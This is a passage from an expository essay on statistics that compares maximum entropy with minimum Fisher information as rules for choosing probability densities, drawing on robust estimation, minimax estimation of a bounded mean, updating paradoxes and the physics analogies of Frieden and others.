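The statistician Peter Huber studied such a problem in 1964. In it, most of an instrument's errors are normal with standard deviation 1, but a fraction ε come from some unknown symmetric distribution, perhaps because people occasionally misread the scale. If a tenth of the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the variance of the average of n readings rises from 1/n to 10.9/n. Huber looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance in long series of readings.

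The answer comes from the density with the smallest Fisher functional among all those the contamination allows. Writing φ for the standard normal density, it is

p₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,

p₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k) exp(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k,

where the total probability fixes k. The centre is normal and the tails are exponential. In the tails, where the contamination can take any shape, the square root of p₀ satisfies the minimising equation −4ψ″ = Eψ with E = −k². When ε is 0.1, k is 1.14 and the functional is 0.671, compared with 1 for the normal density.

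*A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (Koenker and Gu, 2026) gives this density's negative slope divided by its height, −p₀′/p₀, which equals x in the centre and stays at k or −k in the tails. The maximum-likelihood estimator for p₀, which is Huber's estimator, therefore limits the influence of extreme readings. Like the average, it is the value around which the deviations sum to zero, but any deviation larger than k in size is first reduced to k or −k.

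With 10 per cent contamination, the variance of this estimator in long series never exceeds 1.49/n, whereas the median guarantees only 1.94/n. Contamination does the most damage when it lies entirely beyond ±k, because every bad reading then has the largest permitted influence, and moving it further out makes no difference. Since 1.49 is 1/0.671, the Cramér-Rao bound implies that no unbiased estimator can do better when the errors have density p₀. The minimum-Fisher density is therefore the least favourable one for this task. The protection adds little variance when there is no contamination, leaving it at 1.08/n.

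Maximum entropy gives no answer to Huber's problem. The contamination can be as wide as one likes, so the entropy has no upper limit.

Yet p₀ would be a strange opinion to hold about the errors. It gives a probability of 0.004 to an error larger than 5, although the known facts allow anything from almost zero to 0.1. Huber had expected much heavier tails. The tails are light because extreme errors are easy to recognise and discount, so the most harmful contamination is close enough to the centre to be mistaken for ordinary error. Someone who believed p₀ would be confident that gross errors are rare, when all they know is that such errors would be easy to handle.

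### Brown's identity

In a second problem, an analyst wants to estimate the unknown position itself, a number θ with prior density g. The analyst measures θ once, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The Bayes risk is the smallest expected squared error that any estimate can achieve under this prior. An identity named after the statistician Lawrence Brown relates this risk to the Fisher functional.

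The best estimate is the expectation of θ given the reading y. The density of the reading is the prior blurred by the noise,

f(y) = ∫ φ(y − θ) g(θ) dθ.

The derivative of φ(y − θ) with respect to y is −(y − θ)φ(y − θ). So f′(y) is f(y) times the expected value of θ − y given the reading, and

E(θ | y) = y + f′(y)/f(y).

The noise is Z = y − θ, and its expectation given y is −f′(y)/f(y). Estimating θ amounts to estimating Z, since the analyst knows their sum. The expected squared error is therefore the expectation of Z², which is 1, minus the expectation of (f′/f)²:

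Bayes risk = 1 − I(f).

For noise with variance v, *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2019) gives the risk as v − v²I(f) and checks the formula with a normal prior. If the prior has variance A and the noise has variance 1, the reading has variance 1 + A, so I(f) is 1/(1 + A) and the risk is A/(1 + A).

The hardest prior is thus the one whose blurred density has the smallest Fisher functional, and this holds exactly for every set of priors. The functional is computed from the density of the reading, not from the prior. Feldman (1991), in *Constrained Minimax Estimation of the Mean of the Normal-Distribution with Known Variance*, considers priors that have an upper limit on an even moment, such as the mean square. The hardest prior is normal if the mean square is limited and no other constraint matters. Otherwise it is discrete, with all its probability on separate points.

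Koenker and Gu use Brown's identity to connect this problem with Huber's. An analyst who does not fully trust a prior can allow a fraction ε of it to be anything, then prepare for the worst case. If the original prior puts all its probability on θ = 0, this is a problem that Colin Mallows posed in 1978. It differs from Huber's because the noise blurs the contamination too. Mallows conjectured that the worst contamination sits on the integers, with probabilities that decline exponentially. In Koenker and Gu's calculations, the decline is nearly exponential, but the gaps between the points vary from about 1.3 to 2.

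### A quantity between known limits

Suppose the analyst knows only that θ lies between −m and m. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (Montiel Olea and Zubova, 2026) describes the standard approach. The minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case risk any estimator can achieve, equals the largest Bayes risk any prior on the interval can produce. Exactly one prior produces this risk, and that prior always puts all its probability on finitely many points.

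For short intervals, this prior looks nothing like the cos² density. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that when the interval is no wider than about two standard deviations of the noise, the hardest prior puts half its probability at each end. When m is 1, the best estimate is tanh(y), with a minimax risk of 0.45. The best rule that multiplies the reading by a constant uses m²/(1 + m²) and has a worst-case risk of 0.5.

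For long intervals, the cos² density appears. Bickel (1981), in *Minimax Estimation of the Mean of a Normal Distribution*, proved that the minimax risk is

1 − π²/m² + terms smaller than 1/m²,

and that the prior (1/m) cos²(πθ/(2m)) is approximately least favourable, "rather than the naively expected uniform density". If one rescales the exact least favourable priors to the interval from −1 to 1, they converge to the cos² density as m grows. Melkman and Ritov (1987), in *Minimax estimation of the mean of a general distribution*, call this "somewhat surprising" and extend Bickel's results to noise that is not normal but has a finite fourth moment.

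Brown's identity makes the result less surprising. When the interval is long, unit noise hardly changes a smooth prior, so I(f) is close to I(g). The cos² density has the smallest possible I(g), which is π²/m². In *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures*, Barletta and Dytso (2026) show that the Bayes risk under the cos² prior is at least m²/(m² + π²) for every m.

If the plank is between 0 and 2 metres long and the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, m is 100. Using the reading as the estimate gives an expected squared error of 1 square centimetre. The best estimate reduces this to 0.991 under the uniform prior and to 0.999 under the cos² prior. The reduction is smaller under the cos² prior because knowing the range helps mainly near the ends, where that prior puts very little probability.

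The result does not depend on squared error alone. Levit (1980), in *On the second order asymptotically minimax estimates*, considers any loss l that depends only on the size of the error, never falls as the error grows, and does not grow too fast. With Z standard normal and errors measured in standard deviations of the noise, the minimax risk is approximately

E(l(Z)) − (π²/(2m²)) E((Z² − 1) l(Z)).

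For squared error, this is Bickel's formula, and for absolute error it is 0.80 × (1 − π²/(2m²)). Levit's formula also covers n readings, because averaging them reduces the noise and so multiplies m by √n. In several dimensions, *Second-Order Asymptotically Minimax Estimates for the Mean of a Normal Population* (Berkhin and Levit, 1980) links the correction to a similar equation's lowest solution that is zero on the boundary of the permitted region.

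The choice of what to estimate matters more. *Generalized van Trees inequality* (2024) derives lower bounds on the error in estimating quantities that do not vary smoothly with the parameter θ, such as the larger of θ and zero. For these quantities, the squared cosine with the smallest Fisher information does not necessarily give the strongest bound.

The results for long intervals also hold only in the limit. For the plank, Barletta and Dytso's bounds imply that the exact least favourable prior is concentrated on a finite set of at least 32 lengths, none with a probability above 0.04. The prior's own Fisher functional is infinite, and the density of the reading is smooth only because of the noise. Someone who adopted this prior as an opinion would be certain that the plank has one of these lengths, although nothing in the known range supports that. The prior makes estimation as hard as possible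 because the lengths are too close together for the measurement to distinguish reliably.

### Before and after the measurement

The entropies of the two priors for the plank show what being hard to locate measures. After a reading, the expected entropy that remains is

H(prior) + H(noise) − H(reading).

This is the entropy of the noise minus the amount by which blurring raises the entropy of the prior. Blurring raises the entropy of the cos² density less, so the person who started with it is 0.0085 nats more uncertain after the measurement, even though they were 0.307 nats less uncertain before it.

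A prior that is hard to locate adds very little to an accurate measurement. It is uncommitted in a valid sense, which suits a statistician who wants a guarantee for an estimator that will always have a measurement to work with. But this is the wrong sense for someone who has to give odds on the length before measuring it, because they have only the prior to use.

Dimitrov describes his rule as complementary to the statistician José Bernardo's reference priors, which maximise the effect of the information gained from data. When the interval is long and measurements are equally accurate throughout it, Bernardo's prior is close to uniform. A person who starts with the uniform density gains an average of 3.89 nats from measuring the plank, and one who starts with the cos² density gains 3.57. Unlike the entropies of the priors, these gains do not depend on the coordinate used for the length.

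## The two rules put to the same tests

We can put both maximum entropy and the minimum-Fisher rule through consistency tests like Shore and Johnson's. Both rules pass the first one.

### Two quantities with no known link

Suppose a carpenter knows something about a plank's length x and something about its width y, but nothing that connects the two. For two quantities, the Fisher functional adds the squared slopes in both directions:

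I(p) = ∫∫ ((∂p/∂x)² + (∂p/∂y)²)/p dx dy.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the marginal densities, for the length alone and the width alone. Carlen (1991), in *Superadditivity of Fisher's information and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities*, proved that I(p) is at least I(p₁) + I(p₂). Luo (2016), in *Superadditivity of Fisher Information*, finds it remarkable that the proof came only in 1991, since Fisher had introduced his measure in 1925.

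Van Drie (2026), in *The Principle of Minimum Justified Correlation Part I*, gives a short proof. At a fixed length, the average of ∂ ln p/∂x over the possible widths is d ln p₁/dx. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, and adding the variances for the two directions gives

I(p) − I(p₁) − I(p₂) = ∫∫ p |∇ ln(p/(p₁p₂))|² dx dy,

where ∇ collects the slopes in both directions. The right-hand side is zero only if p is the product p₁p₂, which makes length and width independent. If every known fact concerns only one of the two quantities, replacing p by p₁p₂ keeps the facts satisfied and lowers the functional. The minimum-Fisher rule therefore treats the quantities as independent, as maximum entropy does. On this test it does better than the order-2 entropy, which made the red die evidence about the blue one.

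Kagan and Landsman gave a statistical reason for Carlen's inequality in *Statistical meaning of Carlen's superadditivity of the Fisher information*. Suppose an instrument's error depends on the temperature. Someone who records the temperature along with the reading can correct for part of the error, and so estimate the true value more accurately than someone who has only the reading. Recording the temperature helps unless the error and temperature are independent.

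Van Drie compares the two measures of dependence for a pair of standard normal quantities with correlation R. The entropy lost through the correlation is −½ ln(1 − R²), and the Fisher information gained is 2R²/(1 − R²). When R is 0.5, these are 0.14 and 0.67. When R is 0.99, they are 1.96 and 98.5, because the joint density is then a narrow ridge with steep sides.

Van Drie concludes from such results that we should choose the feasible distribution with the least correlation, a "principle of minimum justified correlation". Both rules do this when the marginal densities are fixed, but the principle doesn't help us choose those densities. A single length has nothing to be correlated with, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either the uniform or the cos² density.

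### News about one half of a range

The two rules differ when the facts concern separate regions of a single quantity. *The statistical origins of quantum mechanics* (2008) traces the difference to the equations. Both measures are additive for independent quantities, but maximising entropy gives an algebraic equation for the density, while minimising Fisher information gives a differential equation, which ties the density in one region to the density in neighbouring regions.

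Suppose the plank is between 0 and 2 metres long, and the carpenter learns that the probability of a length below 1 metre is 0.8. Maximum entropy spreads 0.8 evenly over the lower half and 0.2 evenly over the upper half. Given that the plank is longer than 1 metre, the probability that it is shorter than 1.5 metres is ½, and it would still be ½ if the carpenter had learned that the probability of a length below 1 metre was 0.2.

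Under the minimum-Fisher rule, the square root ψ of the density satisfies −4ψ″ = Eψ in each half, with a different constant E, and the two pieces must have the same height and slope at 1 metre. If the carpenter hears that the probability of a length below 1 metre is 0.8, ψ is proportional to sin(2.24x) below 1 metre and to sinh(1.64(2 − x)) above it. Given a length above 1 metre, the probability that it is below 1.5 metres is then 0.92. It would be 0.82 if he had heard 0.5, and 0.73 if he had heard 0.2. When most of the probability lies below 1 metre, the density has to fall steeply at that point, which concentrates the upper half's probability near 1 metre.

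That is sensible if planks come in all lengths, because those just over 1 metre are then probably about as common as those just under it, and information about the shorter planks is evidence about the longer ones. But if the supplier sorts planks at 1 metre and sells the two groups separately, the share of short planks is no evidence about the lengths of the long ones. The minimum-Fisher rule treats the distribution as smooth at 1 metre in both cases, although the carpenter had not said which case applied.

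### Learning one of two quantities exactly

Dimitrov himself found that slopes cause trouble in updating. In 2007 he looked for every measure of the distance from a prior m to a new density p that may depend on slopes, adds for independent quantities, and ignores regions of zero probability. He arrived at the family

S = c ln ∫ p (p/m)^α exp(β(d ln(p/m)/dx)²) dx.

When β is zero, this is a Rényi distance. When α and β shrink to zero together, it becomes a weighted sum of relative entropy and the relative Fisher information, ∫ p (d ln(p/m)/dx)² dx. The physicist Péter Ván had derived a sum of this kind shortly before.

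Dimitrov then requires the measure to respect the product rule of probability. If someone has a joint prior for x and y and learns y exactly, their new density for x must be the prior density of x conditional on y. He shows that this fails in general unless β is zero.

Minimising relative Fisher information can fail badly. In one example, the heights of fathers and sons, measured in standard deviations from their averages, have a joint normal density with correlation R = 0.5. We learn that a father's height is exactly 1. Conditioning on this gives his son an expected height of 0.5, but minimising relative Fisher information gives 2R/(1 + R²), or 0.8. The results differ because relative Fisher information also counts the prior's slope in the direction of the father's height, even though that height is now known. With the father's height fixed at 1, this slope is zero only if the son's height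 is 2, because a son of height 2 has a father with an expected height of 1. Including the slope therefore moves the son's expected height up from 0.5 towards 2.

Dimitrov's second reason to drop the slopes is that changing the unit of x changes β. This rules out mixtures, since the balance between entropy and slope would depend on whether x is measured in metres or centimetres. It does not rule out relative Fisher information on its own, because a change of unit multiplies the whole functional by a constant and leaves its minimum where it was. The case for dropping the slopes entirely therefore depends on the product rule.

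When β is zero, the Rényi distances remain, and Dimitrov chooses among them by imagining three researchers with the same prior. The first measures the average of a function of x and updates, then reads a colleague's average of a function of y and updates again. The colleague updates on the y average first and the x average second. The third researcher reads both results and updates once. The three agree only if the factor that multiplies the prior turns sums into products. That factor must therefore be exponential, which singles out relative entropy.

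This argument needs a condition that Dimitrov leaves out. In the example of fathers and sons, suppose the two measurements show an expected height of 1 for both groups. The first researcher, who hears about the sons first, also raises the fathers to 0.5. Raising the fathers to 1 on the second report then pushes the sons to 1.25. The second researcher, who hears about the fathers first, ends with sons at 1 and fathers at 1.25. The third, who hears both reports together, has both at 1. The three agree if the prior makes x and y independent, which is still enough to exclude the other Rényi distances. Otherwise they have to keep the earlier constraints in force, as Caticha and Giffin recommend. Dimitrov notes the corresponding problem when the researchers measure two functions of the same variable, and complains that a record of old constraints makes the prior redundant.

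### Assigning first and updating afterwards

Dimitrov ends by using the Fisher functional to assign the first density and relative entropy to update it. Each rule has its own argument, but the two are incompatible.

Suppose the carpenter knows only that the plank is between 0 and 2 metres long and assigns the cos² density. He then learns that it is shorter than 1 metre. Updating by relative entropy means conditioning, so he keeps the lower half of the curve, which rises from zero to a peak at 1 metre. The probability that the plank is longer than 0.75 metres is now 0.48. A second carpenter, who knew from the start that the plank was between 0 and 1 metre long, assigns a cos² density to that range, with its peak at half a metre. He gives lengths above 0.75 metres a probability of 0.09, although both carpenters now know the same thing about the plank. With maximum entropy, both answers are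 0.25.

The order in which facts are learned can also matter under maximum entropy when one of them is an expectation. A gambler who assigns probabilities from an expected score of 4.5 and then learns that the throw was even ends with an expected score of 4.91, not 4.5. It is debatable whether the original expectation still holds after the news. There is no such doubt about the plank, since a plank shorter than 1 metre is also shorter than 2.

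The carpenter could assign afresh whenever he learns something instead of updating, but this breaks the product rule and lets a dealer profit. Before the news, he values at 48p a ticket that pays £1 if the plank is between 0.75 and 1 metre long and is refunded if it is over 1 metre. After learning that the plank is under 1 metre, he would sell the same ticket for 9p. So the division of labour fails in the case it was designed for, where someone starts with no probabilities and later learns more. The edge condition causes the conflict here. If slopes at the limits did not count, both carpenters would start from uniform densities and agree, though the news about one half of the range would still change the other half.

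### Units and coordinates

For a single quantity, dividing every length by a hundred multiplies the Fisher functional by 10,000, but the same distribution still minimises it. With two different kinds of quantity, the choice of units can change the answer. Suppose a workshop scores each plank by adding the square of its length error in millimetres to the square of its weight error in grams, and the average score is 2. The smallest Fisher functional for an expected square A is 1/A, so in millimetres and grams the rule minimises 1/A + 1/B with A + B = 2, and each error gets an expected square of 1. If we express the weights in kilograms when calculating the functional, the second term becomes 1,000,000/B, and the rule assigns 1.998 of the total to the weight error and 0.002 to the length error. Maximum entropy assigns 1 to each whichever units we use, because changing units only adds a constant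 to the entropy.

To avoid this, we have to specify how much a gram counts relative to a millimetre. In general, the rule needs a metric, which defines the distance between nearby points. Reginatto includes one explicitly. For a quantum particle, the mass supplies the metric, but a carpenter has nothing that supplies one.

A single quantity needs a metric too once we allow coordinates that are not proportional to each other. If the side of a square is between 0 and 1 metre, the minimum-Fisher density for the side gives a probability of ½ that the side is below half a metre, while the minimum-Fisher density for the area gives 0.09. Maximum entropy with a constant reference measure gave ½ and ¼, so the minimum-Fisher rule is more sensitive to the choice of coordinate. It also still requires a choice equivalent to the reference measure, which Dimitrov had hoped to avoid. Along a line, deciding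 which distances are equal is the same as deciding which intervals get equal weight, so the metric and the measure m carry the same information, and a justification for either would also justify the other.

### Counting paths instead of draws

Maximum entropy can be defended by counting, because Sanov's theorem shows that relative entropy determines how unlikely different frequencies are in many independent draws. The Fisher functional has a similar defence, because Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan proved in the 1970s that it plays the same role for the share of time a random path spends in each place.

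The path is a Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk with many tiny steps, whose position has variance T after time T. Over a long time, the probability that the path divides its time between places in proportion to a density p falls roughly like

exp(−T I(p)/8).

Sanov's theorem has N in place of T and relative entropy in place of I(p)/8. If the path meets an unlikely condition, it almost always does so in the least unlikely way, the one with the smallest Fisher functional.

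Suppose the path starts at zero and stays between −1 and 1. The smallest value of the functional on that interval is π², so the probability of this is about exp(−1.23T), and the density of the time spent at x is cos²(πx/2). The cosine is squared because a path that is at x halfway through must have stayed inside until then and must stay inside afterwards. Each requirement contributes a factor proportional to cos(πx/2), since a path near the edge is likely to have come from outside or to leave soon. At the last moment only the first requirement applies, so the density is (π/4)cos(πx/2), and the probability of being in the middle half of the interval is 0.71, compared with 0.82 halfway through.

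So the minimum-Fisher density for a known range is the right answer for someone who knows that a particle has been wandering freely and has not yet left the interval. If the walls reflect the particle instead, it spends equal time everywhere, which matches the version of the rule that ignores slopes at the edges. Independent draws kept only if they fall between −1 and 1 retain the shape of their original density inside the interval, so they stay uniform if that density was uniform there. Each theorem applies to its own way of producing data. The argument from the wandering particle does not apply to a plank whose length is between 0 and 2 metres, because the length has not been wandering between those limits.

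### What agreement with physics can show

Physics supplies the most striking argument for the Fisher functional. A quantum particle of mass m with potential energy V(x) has a lowest energy W, and the corresponding ψ solves the Schrödinger equation,

−(ħ²/2m)ψ″ + Vψ = Wψ,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Multiplying by 8m/ħ² turns this into the minimising equation −4ψ″ + λCψ = Eψ, with C = V and λ = 8m/ħ². The reason is simple. As Van Drie shows, the expected kinetic energy of a particle with a real ψ is ħ²/8m times the Fisher functional. Minimising the functional for a given expected potential energy is therefore minimising kinetic energy for a given potential energy, and the state of lowest total energy does that by definition. In an earlier paper, Van Drie, in *A generalization of Jaynes' principle*, took this to explain why an electron does not collapse onto the nucleus. The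 collapse would lower its potential energy, but only by squeezing its density into a steep peak.

The minimum-Fisher rule matches quantum mechanics only in part. In the rule, the known expectation determines λ, whereas in quantum mechanics the mass and Planck's constant determine it. Dimitrov remarks that quantum systems behave as if they were all in contact with one universal thermostat. The match also covers only the lowest state. A particle between two walls can also be in the next state up, whose density has two humps and four times the Fisher information.

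Maximum entropy also has successes in physics, and sometimes both rules apply to the same problem. Suppose we know only that a particle is above the ground and that its expected height is μ. Maximum entropy gives an exponential density, highest at the ground. This closely matches the distribution of air molecules, with μ at about 8 kilometres. The minimum-Fisher rule gives the squared Airy function from the bus example, which is zero at the ground and highest at 0.85μ. This is the probability density for the height of a very slow neutron in its lowest energy state above a mirror, where μ is about 9 thousandths of a millimetre. Physicists reported evidence of such states in 2002.

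Someone who knew only the expected height could not tell which density to use. They would also need a physical fact, namely whether the particle was exchanging heat with its surroundings or was in its lowest quantum state. Reginatto's stability argument likewise depends on an assumption about what keeps disturbing the particles.

The optical scientist B. Roy Frieden went much further. His 1998 book, *Physics from Fisher Information*, set out to derive most of known physics from a principle he called extreme physical information. Lavis and Streater describe the method in a 2002 review of the same title. A measurement yields Fisher information I, which is at most the "bound information" J contained in the phenomenon itself. Frieden requires the difference I − J to be stationary, meaning that small changes in ψ leave it unchanged to first order. Because I contains the square of a slope, the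 result is a second-order differential equation, the usual form of a physical law, and the rest of the law has to come from J.

Frieden and Soffer (2000), in *A Critical Comparison of Three Information-Based Approaches to Physics*, argue that extreme physical information is superior to both maximum entropy and minimum Fisher information because it solves for its own constraints. The other two methods require someone to choose a prior or constraints, a choice Frieden and Soffer consider subjective.

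Lavis and Streater show that the central example, Frieden's derivation of the Schrödinger equation, assumes its conclusion. Frieden sets J equal to I and rewrites it as 8m/ħ² times the expected kinetic energy. He then replaces the kinetic energy with the total energy minus the potential energy, and varies I − J. But if J equals I for every ψ, the difference is always zero and there is nothing to vary. The replacement is legitimate only for a ψ that already solves the Schrödinger equation.

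They find a related fault in Frieden's derivation of the Boltzmann distribution. He integrates by parts and drops the boundary term at the lowest energy, although that term is not zero for an exponential density. The exponential's nonzero value at its lower boundary also makes its Fisher functional infinite in the bus problem.

The University of Arizona's *Fisher Information*, an online essay on Frieden's work, describes the errors in the first edition as minor and says that the second corrects them. The circular step is a larger problem, because it is where the potential energy enters. Shalizi complains more broadly, in *Laboring to Bring Forth a Mouse*, that the bound information is whatever Frieden needs to reach the equation he wants. Frieden's I and J play the same parts as kinetic and potential energy in ordinary mechanics. Physicists get second-order equations by including kinetic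 energy, which is also a squared derivative, and choose the potential energy to suit the system. Frieden's programme has since changed direction too. Frieden and Gatenby (2014), in *Principle of Maximum Fisher Information from Hardy's Axioms Applied to Statistical Systems*, argue for making Fisher information as large as possible. Fisher information can be useful for deriving physical equations at its minimum, its maximum or any stationary point, so that usefulness is not evidence that minimizing it is cautious.

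Luo's elementary game of 2002 is a cleaner comparison. It imitates experiments with polarised light, in which a photon passes a filter with a probability p(θ) that depends on the angle θ between them. The probability is 1 at 0° and 0 at 90°. For a yes-or-no result, the Fisher information about the angle is p′²/(p(1 − p)). If we write p as cos²φ, this becomes 4φ′², and its total over all the angles is smallest when φ grows in a straight line from 0° to 90°. Then φ = θ and

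p(θ) = cos²θ,

which is Malus's law, the one that light obeys. Maximising the total Shannon entropy instead pushes p towards ½ at every angle in between, and no continuous law reaches that limit.

Fisher information succeeds here, but on a different task. Luo is looking for a law that connects the probabilities at neighbouring angles, and it is reasonable to expect such a law to change gradually. The gambler and the carpenter each want a single distribution for one unknown outcome. The facts they start with do not include a connection between neighbouring values, so assuming one would add information.

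### The results side by side

| Test | Maximum entropy | Minimum Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts about two quantities | Independent | Independent |
| Plank over 1 m: probability that it is under 1.5 m, if the probability of under 1 m was 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.50 or 0.50 | 0.73 or 0.92 |
| Son's expected height after learning that the father's is 1, using the relative form of each measure | 0.5, as conditioning requires | 0.8 |
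| Plank under 1 m: probability that it is over 0.75 m, by updating or by assigning afresh | 0.25 or 0.25 | 0.48 or 0.09 |
| Side of a square below half a metre, working with the side or the area | 0.50 or 0.25 | 0.50 or 0.09 |
| Combined error score of 2, with weights in grams or kilograms: share due to length | 1 or 1 | 1 or 0.002 |
| Long-run frequencies it describes | Independent draws | Time spent by a Brownian path |
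| Known expected height: where the density occurs | Air molecules | Slow neutrons in their lowest state |
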